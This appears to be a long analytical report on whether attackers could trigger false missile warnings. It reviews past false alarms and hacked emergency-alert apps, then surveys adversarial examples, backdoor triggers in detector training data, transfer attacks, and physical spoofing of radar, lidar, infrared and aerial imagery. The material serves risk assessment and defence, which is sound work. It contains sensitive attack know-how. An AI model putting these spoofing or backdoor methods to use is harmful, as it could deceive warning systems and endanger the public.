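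He later learned that there had been thunderstorms and rough seas that night. The blips had never formed steady tracks toward the destroyers, as attacking boats would have. He concluded that no torpedo boats had attacked and that the blips were caused by the weather, not by deception.

This is one man's recollection after thirty-five years, but historians have reached the same conclusion. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, found in a study declassified in 2005 that no attack took place that night. He also found that the material the agency's staff gave the government left out most of the intercepted messages suggesting there had been no attack.

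The White House asked whether the reported boats were real or an enemy trick, but they were neither. Because the question did not include other explanations, an expert's failure to find spoofing seemed to support the report of an attack. The destroyers' crews had both radar and sonar contacts, but Poteat points out that storms make a ship's radar unreliable and its sonar even more so. Two sensors that appear to provide dual phenomenology can therefore go wrong together without an adversary, if the same conditions disturb both.

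Haste is only part of the explanation, because about half a day passed between the first reports and the president's televised announcement, whereas a missile attack might leave him ten minutes or so. During that time Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the *Maddox*, cabled that many of the contacts looked doubtful and advised a complete evaluation before any further action. He later reported that he still thought the first ambush that night had been genuine, and the strikes went ahead.

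### A fake story and a nuclear reminder, December 2016

On 20 December 2016, AWD News published the story that Johnson uses as an example, about an Israeli nuclear threat to Pakistan. Three days later, Pakistan's defence minister, Asif, tweeted that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel issued a denial the next day.

It was a poor forgery. The forger attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had resigned as Israel's defence minister in May, so anyone who checked the name would have become suspicious. Pakistan and Israel have no diplomatic relations, which may partly explain why their defence ministries discussed nuclear weapons on social media.

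The story was false, but nobody has established who was behind it or what they wanted. Sites of this kind often publish inventions to attract readers and advertising, and there is no sign that the author hoped to start a war. Asif was also reacting to a supposed threat of future action, so a denial a day later came in time.

### Fake nuclear alerts in Ukraine and Russia, November 2026

Shortly before 11 pm on 1 November 2026, hackers began sending false warnings through Air Alert, an app Ukrainians rely on for news of incoming missiles and drones. The app had 6.6 million active users in January. People in Kyiv received warnings of radiation, a chemical attack and street fighting. The hackers also sent a message in Russian about a nationwide nuclear alert. Meduza's *Emergency alert apps hacked in Russia and Ukraine* (2026) translates the end of the message as "Don't worry, the Oreshnik is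 coming!" The Oreshnik is a Russian ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads.

Hours later, hackers used the Russian emergencies ministry's app to tell Russians that nuclear warheads were on their way to every region and that they should shelter in their cellars with three weeks' food. Both governments confirmed that hackers had sent the messages.

The intruders in Ukraine had little to forge, because the app already had standard warnings for radiation, chemical attack and street fighting, each with its own sound, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's air raid alert app to also warn of chemical attacks*. The developers say in 24 Канал's *Розробники "Повітряної тривоги" дали розлогий коментар про злам застосунка* (2026) that the intruders got into the control panel used by the operators on duty. Those operators can send an alert by pressing a single button, and The Counteroffensive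 reports that they once set off the radiation warning by mistake. A reporter in Kyiv who received several of the fake alerts thought they looked genuine, and they came with the app's usual voice.

Many people in Kyiv still quickly recognised the alerts as fake. Ukrainian law requires officials to use Ukrainian, so a joking message in Russian was clearly not official. The air force denied the threat on Telegram shortly afterwards, and the sirens and other warning channels were working normally. AsiaOne's *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026) quotes a businessman who checked with family and friends and found that none of them had panicked. The fake Russian alert was cruder. Its writers swore at readers and called Russia's regions "swamps". According to Cook (2026), in *Ukraine and Russia hit by hoax nuclear threat alerts after cyberattacks*, they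 also described nuclear warheads on Ukrainian P1-SUN drones, but these are small interceptors and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

The calm is encouraging, but it is mainly evidence of how people react to clumsy hoaxes. If the hackers had sent the standard warnings without the joke, people would have had to rely on the air force's denial. The reports of calm also come from a few interviews and from officials who had strong reasons to stress it.

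Reuters could not verify who was responsible. Wilkins (2026), in *Residents Horrified as Hackers Seize Control of Emergency Alert System*, took the attacks on both countries as a sign that an uninvolved party was behind them, which would resemble the double-sided attack Johnson described. But Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*, found a simpler explanation, with a different group claiming each hack. A previously unknown group called Hitcore Corp claimed the hack of the Ukrainian app, and the fake Oreshnik message included a link to a Telegram channel associated with it. DC8044, a group that says it is based in Kyiv, claimed the hack of the Russian app and published technical details. The second attack looks like revenge for the first.

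Lenta.ru's *Российские хакеры при помощи флирта взломали приложение воздушных тревог на Украине* (2026) describes Hitcore as Russian and repeats its claim that it flirted with an administrator until the administrator downloaded an infected file. This fits the developers' account of a compromised operator's computer, though hackers' accounts of their own exploits are unreliable. Ukrainian officials blame Russia, but nobody has shown publicly that Hitcore works for the Russian state.

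None of this amounts to deceiving a military warning system. In Укрінформ's *Кібератака на застосунок «Повітряна тривога» не вплинула на роботу Сил оборони* (2026), the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said that the air force does not own the app and only supplies it with verified information, and that the armed forces kept working as usual. Because the information passes from the military to the public, someone who hacks the app can frighten millions of people without putting a false track on a military radar screen. InternetUA's *Російська хакерська атака на "Повітряну тривогу"* (2026) reported that Ihnat also said ballistic missiles fly too fast for the app to give prompt warning of them. A phone alert would therefore be an unlikely first warning of an Oreshnik launch. The Russian ministry likewise called its own app a supplementary source of information.

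The more likely harm is that people will ignore a real warning later. Ivan Slychko of Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation said such attacks are partly meant to spread distrust and a sense of insecurity (Чиренко, 2026, *В ЦПД пояснили, навіщо хакери зламали додаток "Повітряна тривога"*). The app's developers restored the alerts within two hours but were still repairing the map of incoming threats three days later. They urged people who had deleted the app to reinstall it. The authorities were expecting another large Russian strike at the time.

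Earlier, in 2023, hackers reportedly interrupted several Russian radio stations with fake air-raid warnings. The same year, Antoniuk notes, the group AnonGhost reportedly sent a false message about a nuclear bomb to some users of Red Alert, an Israeli rocket-warning app.

### What the cases have in common

No confirmed deception led anyone to fire a weapon. Armed forces did fire in other incidents, but nobody has proved that someone deceived them. Syria is the only one of the four incidents that may have involved both deception and firing, and that claim rests on the word of one anonymous commander.

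The proven deceptions were also the easier ones to carry out. A website or an operator's control panel is much less protected than a missile-warning radar, and an attacker who takes one over can write the alarm in plain words instead of imitating a missile. But the target can check the claim elsewhere. The Israeli ministry and the Ukrainian air force could each expose the fake because they did not depend on the website or the app.

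Recent experience of real attacks probably made the Syrian crews and the American sailors quicker to see an attack in ambiguous signals. But in Kyiv, nearly five years of war had taught people what a real alert was like and where else to look for confirmation. Few officers have comparable practice with nuclear warnings, because nobody has ever received a genuine one.

No outsider is publicly known to have deceived a strategic missile-warning system, the kind used to detect a nuclear attack. There may be undisclosed cases, though. A state that caught someone trying would have good reason to keep quiet, since an announcement could help the instigator work out how close the attempt came to succeeding.

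## How can a classifier be made to report something that is not there?

The hackers in Kyiv could write their alarm in plain words, but someone who wants a classifier to raise a false alarm needs an adversarial example, an input designed to fall on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary. Such an input often differs too little from an ordinary one for a person to notice. Researchers have studied adversarial examples in neural networks for more than a decade, but the basic effect also appears in a much simpler program.

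### Many small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x is the list of inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The program reports a missile if the score s is above zero. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), turns the score into a probability.

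Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most e. The attacker raises the score the most by adding e to every input with a positive weight and subtracting e from every input with a negative weight. Each change raises the score, and the total rise is e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A hypothetical classifier has 1,000 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is 0.1 in size. If each input moves by e = 0.05, a twentieth of its range, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5. A set of inputs that scored −3, a 5 per cent probability of a missile, then scores +2, or 88 per cent.

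Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each input moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the standard deviation of the score is 0.05 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.16. Moving the score from −3 to zero by chance would take a change of 19 standard deviations, which in practice never happens. Engineers could therefore test this classifier against noise for years without a failure and still know almost nothing about how it responds to a designed input.

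*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) sets out this argument and tests it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent, although people can still read digits altered this way. Training a neural network on images with random noise hardly helped. It still got 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial examples wrong, against 89 per cent when trained without noise. Training on adversarial examples cut its error rate on them to 18 per cent.

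With n equally weighted inputs, a designed change shifts the classifier's output √n times as much as a typical random change of the same size, which is about 32 times for 1,000 inputs but only 5 times for 25. The American false-track filter uses dozens of features, so the argument applies less strongly to it. Many of those features are also physical quantities, such as speed and altitude, that an instigator could not adjust one by one. Software that classifies raw images is probably more exposed because its inputs are thousands of pixels.

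### From linear scores to deep networks

A deep network passes its inputs through many layers, but for a small enough change in those inputs, its output changes roughly as a single weighted sum would. The *gradient*, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly, takes the place of the weights. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate the gradient, shift every input slightly in the direction that moves the output toward the desired result, then recalculate the gradient and repeat.

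Goodfellow and colleagues needed only one such step to make a digit-reading network misclassify 89 per cent of its test images, with an average confidence of almost 98 per cent in the wrong answers. A confidence score, like those the Pentagon wants attached to its planned space and missile alerts, is therefore little protection against an input designed to deceive the classifier.

An attacker doesn't have to start from a picture of a real object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeatedly kept the images that a network scored highest and changed them at random. This produced abstract patterns that people could not recognise but that the network labelled as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence. Regular patterns worked better than static, which reached that confidence for only 45 of 1,000 categories. When they retrained a digit-reading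 network to put such images in a separate category, they could still produce new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

### Creating an object and hiding one

These networks only had to name what was in a picture. A detector also has to decide whether an object is there and where it is, which is closer to the task of a missile-warning system. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attack on a detector must mislead it about whether an object exists, not only about its label.

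An instigator who wants to induce a false alarm needs a *creation attack*, which makes a system report an object that is not there. A *hiding attack*, which makes a system miss an object that is there, would suit a state that was about to fire real missiles. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018) concentrated on hiding objects with posters and stickers, and described its results on creation as preliminary.

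A typical detector proposes many candidate boxes, scores each for the presence of an object, and discards those that score below a threshold. To hide an object, an attacker has to push every box that covers it below the threshold, whereas creating a false one requires lifting only a single box above it. Creating an object is not necessarily easier, because an attacker who starts with an empty background has to supply the whole signal, put it in a plausible place, and make it resemble the right kind of object to the detector. An attacker hiding an object has an existing signal to disrupt, and often owns the object.

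Both work very well in the laboratory. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) attacked several common detectors with full knowledge of how each one worked. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

| Detector | Unaltered images | Hiding attack | Creation attack |
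|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| SSD300 | 76.1 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The results in the last column are less alarming for missile warning than they look. The creation attack filled the pictures with false objects, and an officer who saw hundreds of missiles appear at random would probably suspect a fault. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) describes an attack closer to what an instigator would need. Earlier targeted attacks could only relabel an object that the detector had already found, but this one adds objects of a chosen kind whether or not the picture contains any. In both experiments the attackers could alter the digital image itself, which is much easier than making a real sensor record the same pattern.

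### One image is not a track

Warning software works with tracks, so a single altered image achieves little. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in the cameras of self-driving cars in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. A typical tracker starts a track only after detecting an object in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after failing to detect the object for a longer run of frames. At 30 frames a second, the recommended settings were 6 frames to start a track and 60 to drop one.

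Hiding an object from such a tracker is hard. If an attack succeeds in 98 per cent of frames, independently of one another, the chance of 60 successes in a row is only about 30 per cent. The six-frame rule is a weaker barrier to creating a false object. An attack that works in 70 per cent of frames has a 12 per cent chance of succeeding in any given six, but it would produce a run of six after about 25 frames on average, or less than a second. The false object would also have to appear in consistent positions, and Jia and colleagues thought it very difficult to create a track directly.

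They found it easier to divert an existing track. They erased a car from the picture and inserted a false detection slightly to one side, which gave the tracker a wrong velocity that it kept using after the attack ended. Altering three frames was enough nearly every time in their 20 video clips, whereas attacks on detection alone succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time. The method needs a real object, so it could not make a warning system report a missile in an empty sky.

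A false missile launch would have to last for minutes rather than a fifth of a second. The supposed rocket would have to climb and accelerate like a real one, and its plume would have to disappear when the rocket reached a believable speed and height. Each new measurement could contradict the earlier ones. Fooling a single-image classifier is therefore only part of the task, and perhaps not the hardest part.

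The American false-track filter only removes tracks, so an adversarial example could at most cause it to keep a false one. Something else would first have to put that false track into the system.

### What an attacker needs to know

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) distinguishes attackers by their access to the target. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the complete model and can calculate its gradient, as Chow and colleagues did. An attacker who sees only the outputs can try one input after another and keep those that raise the score. Nguyen and colleagues evolved most of their images this way, but an attacker using this method against a warning system would have to provoke responses from the operational system repeatedly.

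An attacker with no access to the target model can build a *surrogate model* intended to behave like it. The attacker designs an adversarial example against the surrogate and hopes that it also fools the target. Researchers call this *transfer*. It can work because models that learn the same task from similar data often pick up similar patterns.

How well an attack designed on one model works on another depends heavily on how alike the two models are. General attacks that Chow and colleagues designed on one version of the SSD detector lowered another version's score from 79.8 to 38.8. Attacks designed on Faster R-CNN lowered SSD's score only from 76.1 to 75.8, even though the two detectors shared the same underlying image network.

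The same is true of newer detectors. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested printed patterns meant to hide pedestrians. A pattern designed on one YOLO detector succeeded 87 per cent of the time against an older YOLO, but patterns designed on YOLO detectors succeeded only 4 to 30 per cent of the time against Faster R-CNN. Transfer also depended on direction. Patterns made for a transformer, a newer type of network, fooled YOLO detectors about 74 per cent of the time, while those made for YOLO fooled the transformer 16 to 62 per cent of the time. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) also reports poor transfer from older detectors to transformers. But transformers are not inherently safe, because the paper also describes a white-box attack designed for them that makes their detections collapse.

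Published success rates for transferred attacks may be too high. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, warn that the lack of a standard test can bias comparisons between attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that a common test set-up can overestimate transfer because a lucky choice of surrogate can produce a high score. Choosing a good surrogate in advance isn't simple either. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that ranking 68 defended models by their own resistance to attack did not reliably predict how useful they were as surrogates.

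An average success rate is also a poor guide for an instigator, who might get only one chance. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks generally come with no guarantee of success. They can also have unintended effects. In one of Chow and colleagues' examples, an attack meant to change labels made a second detector report extra objects. A missile-warning classifier would be harder to copy than these public models because its design, sensors and data are mostly secret.

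### Triggers planted in training data

An attacker who can tamper with a classifier before it enters service can plant a *backdoor* without having to guess how the classifier works. The attacker alters some of the training examples, or the training itself, so that the finished model gives a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) explains that the model performs much like a normal one when the trigger is absent. Ordinary acceptance tests are therefore unlikely to expose the backdoor.

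*BadDet* (2022) describes four backdoor attacks on object detectors. One, the "object generation attack", makes the detector report a false object where the trigger appears. The other three make it mislabel or miss objects. According to *DETOUR* (2026), backdoors have been studied less in detectors than in classifiers, partly because a detector has to find an object as well as name it.

A backdoor would solve an instigator's problem of having only one chance to deceive the system, since whoever planted the trigger could test it beforehand on a copy of the model. Planting it would be difficult because missile-warning data come largely from a state's own classified sensors, so an outsider would probably need help from an insider or a compromised supplier. The instigator would also have to get the trigger in front of the sensor, or into its data, at the right moment.

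### Why do adversarial examples exist?

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples work, and the answer affects whether better training could remove the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks, which lets many small changes add up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found them less linear in that direction than in random ones, which contradicts a basic assumption of the theory. The arithmetic is exact for a linear classifier but only partly explains the errors of deep networks.

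*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) attributes adversarial examples to the position of the decision boundary. Training examples vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can separate the examples correctly and still tilt along the directions in which they hardly vary, so that it passes very close to the examples.

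A third account is that the errors are a side effect of successful learning. As *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) summarises it, Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that models rely partly on patterns that predict the right answer but that small changes can destroy. Their best evidence was an experiment in which they altered images so that a model misclassified them, labelled the images with those wrong answers, and trained a new model on them. The new model did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the alterations must have contained useful information about the categories, even though people could not see it.

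Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that adversarial examples arise from *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker can slightly change many unrelated features so that their small effects on a target feature add up. In toy models that stored 100 features in 20 units, more superposition made the models more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a full-sized image network, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure.

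*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only possible cause. The explanations may also overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* reports that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to pack together.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometrical explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They adjusted random noise until a network was at least 90 per cent confident that it showed, for example, a cat. For small images made of 3,072 numbers, the resulting "cats" varied in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of a category varied in about 10 by the same measure. The set of images that the network classifies as cats is therefore so large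 that almost any image lies close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets. This correlation doesn't prove the cause, but the explanation fits the fooling images of 2014 well. It is also the most worrying account for false alarms, because it implies that a network would classify a vast number of meaningless inputs as the object in question.

If fragile patterns are useful, a network that ignores them should lose some accuracy. The benchmark results suggest that this is what happens.

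### Has robustness improved?

Hardening has made classifiers more difficult to fool, but mostly on small images and with trade-offs. An ordinary network that gets about 95 per cent of the test images right in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories, gets none right under a strong attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models with the best ordinary ones. The most robust models on three standard image sets are listed below, with accuracy in per cent.

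| Image set | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 99.5 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 96.1 | 75.1 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 91.0 | 78.8 | 62.1 |

Going from zero to 75 per cent is real progress, but the best hardened model still fails on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack. When nobody is attacking, it makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary model. The attacks could change each pixel only slightly, by at most 8 steps out of 255 on the CIFAR sets and 4 on ImageNet. The accuracy figures under attack are upper limits for the models tested, since a better attack could lower them. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so unlisted defences may do better.

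Detectors have received less attention than classifiers. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard SSD detector on everyday photographs, and a creation attack cut its score from 78.7 to 1.9. The researchers then rebuilt the detector to limit how much a small change in the input can alter most of its internal calculations. This raised its score under the same attack to 41.4 but lowered its score on unaltered images to 56.6.

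The trade-off varied with the task. On street scenes, under a weaker attack, the rebuilt detector's score fell only from 76.8 on unaltered images to 74.0, while the standard detector's fell from 79.8 to 21.1. The test on airport runways, where most pictures contain a single very small object, is perhaps closer to missile warning. There the rebuilt detector did almost as well as the standard one on unaltered images, scoring 94.8 against 95.1. Under attack its score fell by more than half, to 45.8, while the standard detector's fell to 4.3.

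None of these tests used missile-warning data, and a classifier of tracks could be much more or much less robust than a classifier of photographs. The tests do show that a classifier's high accuracy in ordinary use is very weak evidence of how it will perform on inputs designed to fool it.

### Older systems can be fooled too

Deception is much older than machine learning, and the CIA's Project PALLADIUM did not target a neural network. *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016) tested the Viola-Jones face detector, a 2001 method in which training only selects and combines simple brightness comparisons designed by people. The attack did not use knowledge of how the algorithm worked, yet it often made the detector report faces in images that did not look like faces to people.

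If a rule is written entirely by hand, anyone who learns its cut-offs for speed and heat knows exactly what to imitate, but the fake still has to show that speed and heat. A learned classifier may label an input as a missile even when the input doesn't resemble one in any way a person would recognise.

To an officer who looks at the raw data, an adversarial example might look like meaningless noise, whereas a forgery good enough to satisfy a sensible hand-written rule might be convincing. The officer can't make that check if the screen shows only the classifier's answer.

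## Do such attacks work on real radar, infrared and imaging sensors?

Most laboratory attacks on classifiers change a digital image after a camera has taken it. An instigator outside a warning system normally can't reach the image, so they have to make a real sensor record something false. Researchers have done this to radars and laser scanners of the kinds that cars use, and a self-driving test car stopped for a wall that was not there. Their work on infrared cameras and overhead photographs has mostly hidden real objects rather than created false ones. No test on a missile-warning sensor appears to be public.

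### Decoys, spoofing and adversarial signatures

An instigator who wants a sensor to report a missile could build a *decoy*, a physical object that gives off the heat or returns the radar echo of a missile. In *spoofing*, the instigator instead sends the sensor a false signal, such as a radio pulse timed to pass for an echo. An *adversarial signature* exploits the mistakes of the classifier that interprets the sensor's data. Unlike a decoy or a spoofed signal, which has to resemble a missile, it only has to be classified as one, and may look like nothing in particular to a person.

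Researchers differ on whether spoofing counts as an adversarial attack. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) treats it as a physical form of adversarial attack, while *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) separates attacks that exploit the algorithm from those that forge an object's distance, speed or direction. The distinction is useful because it shows what danger learned classifiers add. A state could avoid most adversarial signatures by going back to hand-written rules, but a good decoy or spoofed signal would fool those rules too.

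Military decoys are much older than learned classifiers. According to *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States began studying them in the 1950s to get warheads past missile defences. Some decoys copy a warhead closely, while others are cruder but come in much larger numbers. In the 1980s an American programme tested a decoy whose own rocket produced a bright infrared and optical plume to confuse Soviet sensors.

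Good decoys have been hard to make. In a Soviet test in 1961, operators of an experimental defence system could tell inflatable decoys from the real target and intercepted the missile. That account comes from the system's chief designer, who had an interest in its success. CSIS also cites Britain's troubled Chevaline programme as evidence that reliable decoys can take many years and a lot of money to develop.

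These decoys all travelled on real missiles, so an instigator would have to launch a missile to use one, and a warning of that launch would be correct. The decoys could only make the attack look larger than it was.

### Radar: imitating an echo

A convincing false radar echo must come from the right direction, with a delay that matches the false object's distance and a frequency shift that matches its speed toward or away from the radar. A timing error of only 20 billionths of a second moves the false object by 3 metres.

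In *MadRadar* (2023), Hunt, Angell and colleagues attacked a radar that worked like those in cars, without knowing its settings in advance. Their equipment picked up the radar's signals, estimated when it would transmit next, and sent signals that passed for echoes. In 100 physical trials, they tried to make a false object appear at a chosen speed and at a chosen distance between 60 and 200 metres. In 90 per cent of the trials, it appeared within 9.67 metres of that distance and within 1.8 metres a second of that speed.

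This was a creation attack. The team also hid real objects and combined the two methods to make an object seem to move. In one demonstration with two moving cars, the attackers' car was pulling away from the radar but appeared to be approaching it.

The equipment was less capable than a real car radar. It ran at 1.5 gigahertz, whereas car radars use 76 to 81, and the radar under attack could distinguish two objects only if they were at least about 6 metres apart. An error of 9.67 metres was less than twice that distance. In simulations closer to a real car radar, 90 per cent of the successful attacks placed the object with an error of 1.3 metres or less.

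The software was conventional. It detected signals above a threshold, which it adjusted to the background noise, and then grouped neighbouring points into objects. The false signals reached the radar in the form it was built to accept, and the deception did not depend on machine learning.

An object's direction is harder to fake. Hunt and colleagues assumed that the attacker was already in the direction where the false object should appear, and *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* also identifies direction as a special challenge. In *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Zhou and Yan report a way to place false objects at chosen angles, with average errors of 0.45 metres in distance and 2.67 degrees in direction, but they tested it only in a simulator.

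A radar can also vary its timing at random, which makes its signal harder to imitate. When Hunt and colleagues tested this defence, their false objects appeared in much less accurate positions. They then switched to a broader form of interference, which still hid the real car, so random timing protected the radar better against false objects than against the hiding of real ones. The idea dates back to at least 1961, when a jamming device failed in Soviet tests after the operators changed their radar's pulses.

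### Laser ranging: imitating a reflection

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and builds a cloud of points where surfaces reflect the light. To create a false object, an attacker has to send pulses that reach the sensor when reflections from a real one would.

Most early experiments took place over a few metres, with the lidar standing still or moving slowly. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar toward their spoofing equipment on a private outdoor test road. They made four runs at each of six speeds between 10 and 60 kilometres an hour, and began the attack from as far as 110 metres away.

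The attack made a false wall appear ahead of the car as it travelled at 60 kilometres an hour. The wall contained about 250 points on average when the car was 50 to 60 metres away, and about 1,000 at 20 to 30 metres. The braking distance at that speed is around 20 metres, so a car that reacted to the wall would have had to brake hard.

In a separate test, the team attacked a car driving itself at 15 kilometres an hour with open-source software. The car stopped in front of the false wall and stayed there until the attack ended. This is the closest of the experiments described here to an induced false alarm, because a machine acted on an object that did not exist. However, no person had to approve the decision, and a car stopping by mistake does much less harm than a state firing its weapons by mistake.

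This software was also conventional. It grouped nearby points into obstacles by a fixed rule, so the attackers only needed to place enough points in the right spot. The test doesn't show whether a learned detector would have rejected a wall with an unnatural shape or accepted a much sparser one.

The creation attack worked on an older lidar that scans in a predictable order. Many newer models vary the timing of their pulses, originally to stop lidars interfering with one another. This blocks the creation attack, but an attacker can still hide an object by flooding the sensor with pulses. With a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian from a newer lidar in at least 96 per cent of measurements until the car was 20 metres away.

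An attacker can sometimes deceive a sensor without imitating its signal. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how mirrors alone can redirect a lidar's beam to hide a real object or create a plausible false one. In a computer security conference paper summarized in *NDSS 2025*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated using electromagnetic interference instead of laser light to manipulate a lidar's output.

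*Seeing is Deceiving* also shows how a safety rule can help the attacker. A car's camera and lidar often disagree for innocent reasons, such as darkness, so a car designed to be cautious may brake when only the lidar reports an obstacle. Dual phenomenology instead treats a missile attack as unconfirmed until two kinds of sensor report it, so fooling only one kind would not be enough.

Much of the research on cars also focuses on hiding real objects from sensors. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) explains that researchers consider this more dangerous than creating a ghost object, because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. They have therefore studied ghost objects less thoroughly, though these are what an instigator would need to cause a false alarm.

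### Infrared: imitating heat

An ordinary camera records reflected light, so a printed pattern can change the picture. The infrared cameras used to find people at night record their body heat. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that an attacker can't simply reuse a visible pattern in infrared, because hot and cold materials do not reproduce its colours and fine texture. The attacker has to control the temperature the camera measures or block the heat.

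*Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) tested simple shapes meant to hide people from learned infrared detectors. The researchers chose the shapes by trying many and observing only the detector's output. In physical tests at several distances, lines and triangles succeeded about 61 per cent of the time on average, and ellipses 96 per cent.

*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports better concealment than earlier methods in digital and physical tests. It also says that earlier studies used inconsistent tests, so success rates from different papers don't reliably show which attack is stronger.

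These attacks hide people. Published attacks that make infrared detectors report false objects seem to be rare, perhaps partly because creating a false infrared object doesn't take much ingenuity. A forest fire is enough to produce a bright spot. Making the spot behave like a missile is difficult, and a fixed rule about speed or duration would test for that behavior, just as a learned rule might.

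A missile-warning satellite also records a very different picture from a camera used to find people, because even a large plume is a small spot from tens of thousands of kilometres away. The closest public research is on infrared small-target detection, which *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) surveys. It covers several "adversarial" networks, but there the word refers to training two networks in competition to improve detection, rather than to attacks. One design from 2019 uses part of the network to reduce misses and another part to reduce false alarms.

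A small spot leaves less room for an adversarial pattern. In a linear classifier with 9 inputs, one for each pixel of the spot, a designed change has three times the effect of a typical random one. If the software combined 100 successive images of the spot, a designed change would have thirty times the effect, but the attacker would have to control the brightness of each pixel in each image, which no attacker could do with a distant heat source.

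### Overhead photographs: imitating a view from above

Satellite photographs can show that missile launchers have left their bases, as the fake images in one of Johnson's scenarios seemed to, but such photographs do not give immediate warning of an attack. To deceive a program that searches real images, an instigator would have to change how the ground looks from above, at the level of detail the camera can record.

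In *The emerging AI battlespace*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Jingjie He (2026) sorts attacks on such programs into four types. An attacker can corrupt the training data, deceive the finished model, work out which data trained it, or copy it by studying its answers. The second type matters most for sensor-level deception. According to the article, adversarial camouflage, meaning patterns designed to mislead software, "could theoretically create decoys". The resulting false alarms might overwhelm a monitoring system, especially one that tracks moving objects.

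Inducing false alarms with such attacks is still theoretical, because the recent physical experiments on overhead images tested ways to hide vehicles. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed roof decals that a real printer could reproduce. The table gives results for simulated pictures of three vehicles seen from almost directly above, tested against a machine-learning program whose workings the attackers knew.

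| Height of camera | Views of a vehicle tested | Success in hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 68 | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 55 | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 60 | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 55 | 4% |

At greater heights, each pixel covers more ground and the fine parts of the pattern blur together. A satellite partly makes up for its height with a large telescope, so pixel size on the ground is a better comparison than distance. The team designed its decals for pixels 5.6 centimetres wide, which makes a 2-metre decal about 36 pixels across. In the best commercial satellite images, with pixels roughly 30 centimetres wide, it would be about 7 pixels across. An instigator could use a larger pattern, since a false object does not have to fit on a car roof, but an analyst could notice it more easily.

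Shrestha and colleagues also found that much of the apparent effect came from covering part of the vehicle. Against four object detectors, the optimised decals succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than an ordinary decal of the same size. The ordinary decal accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the failures, all of which could easily have been credited to adversarial design without that comparison.

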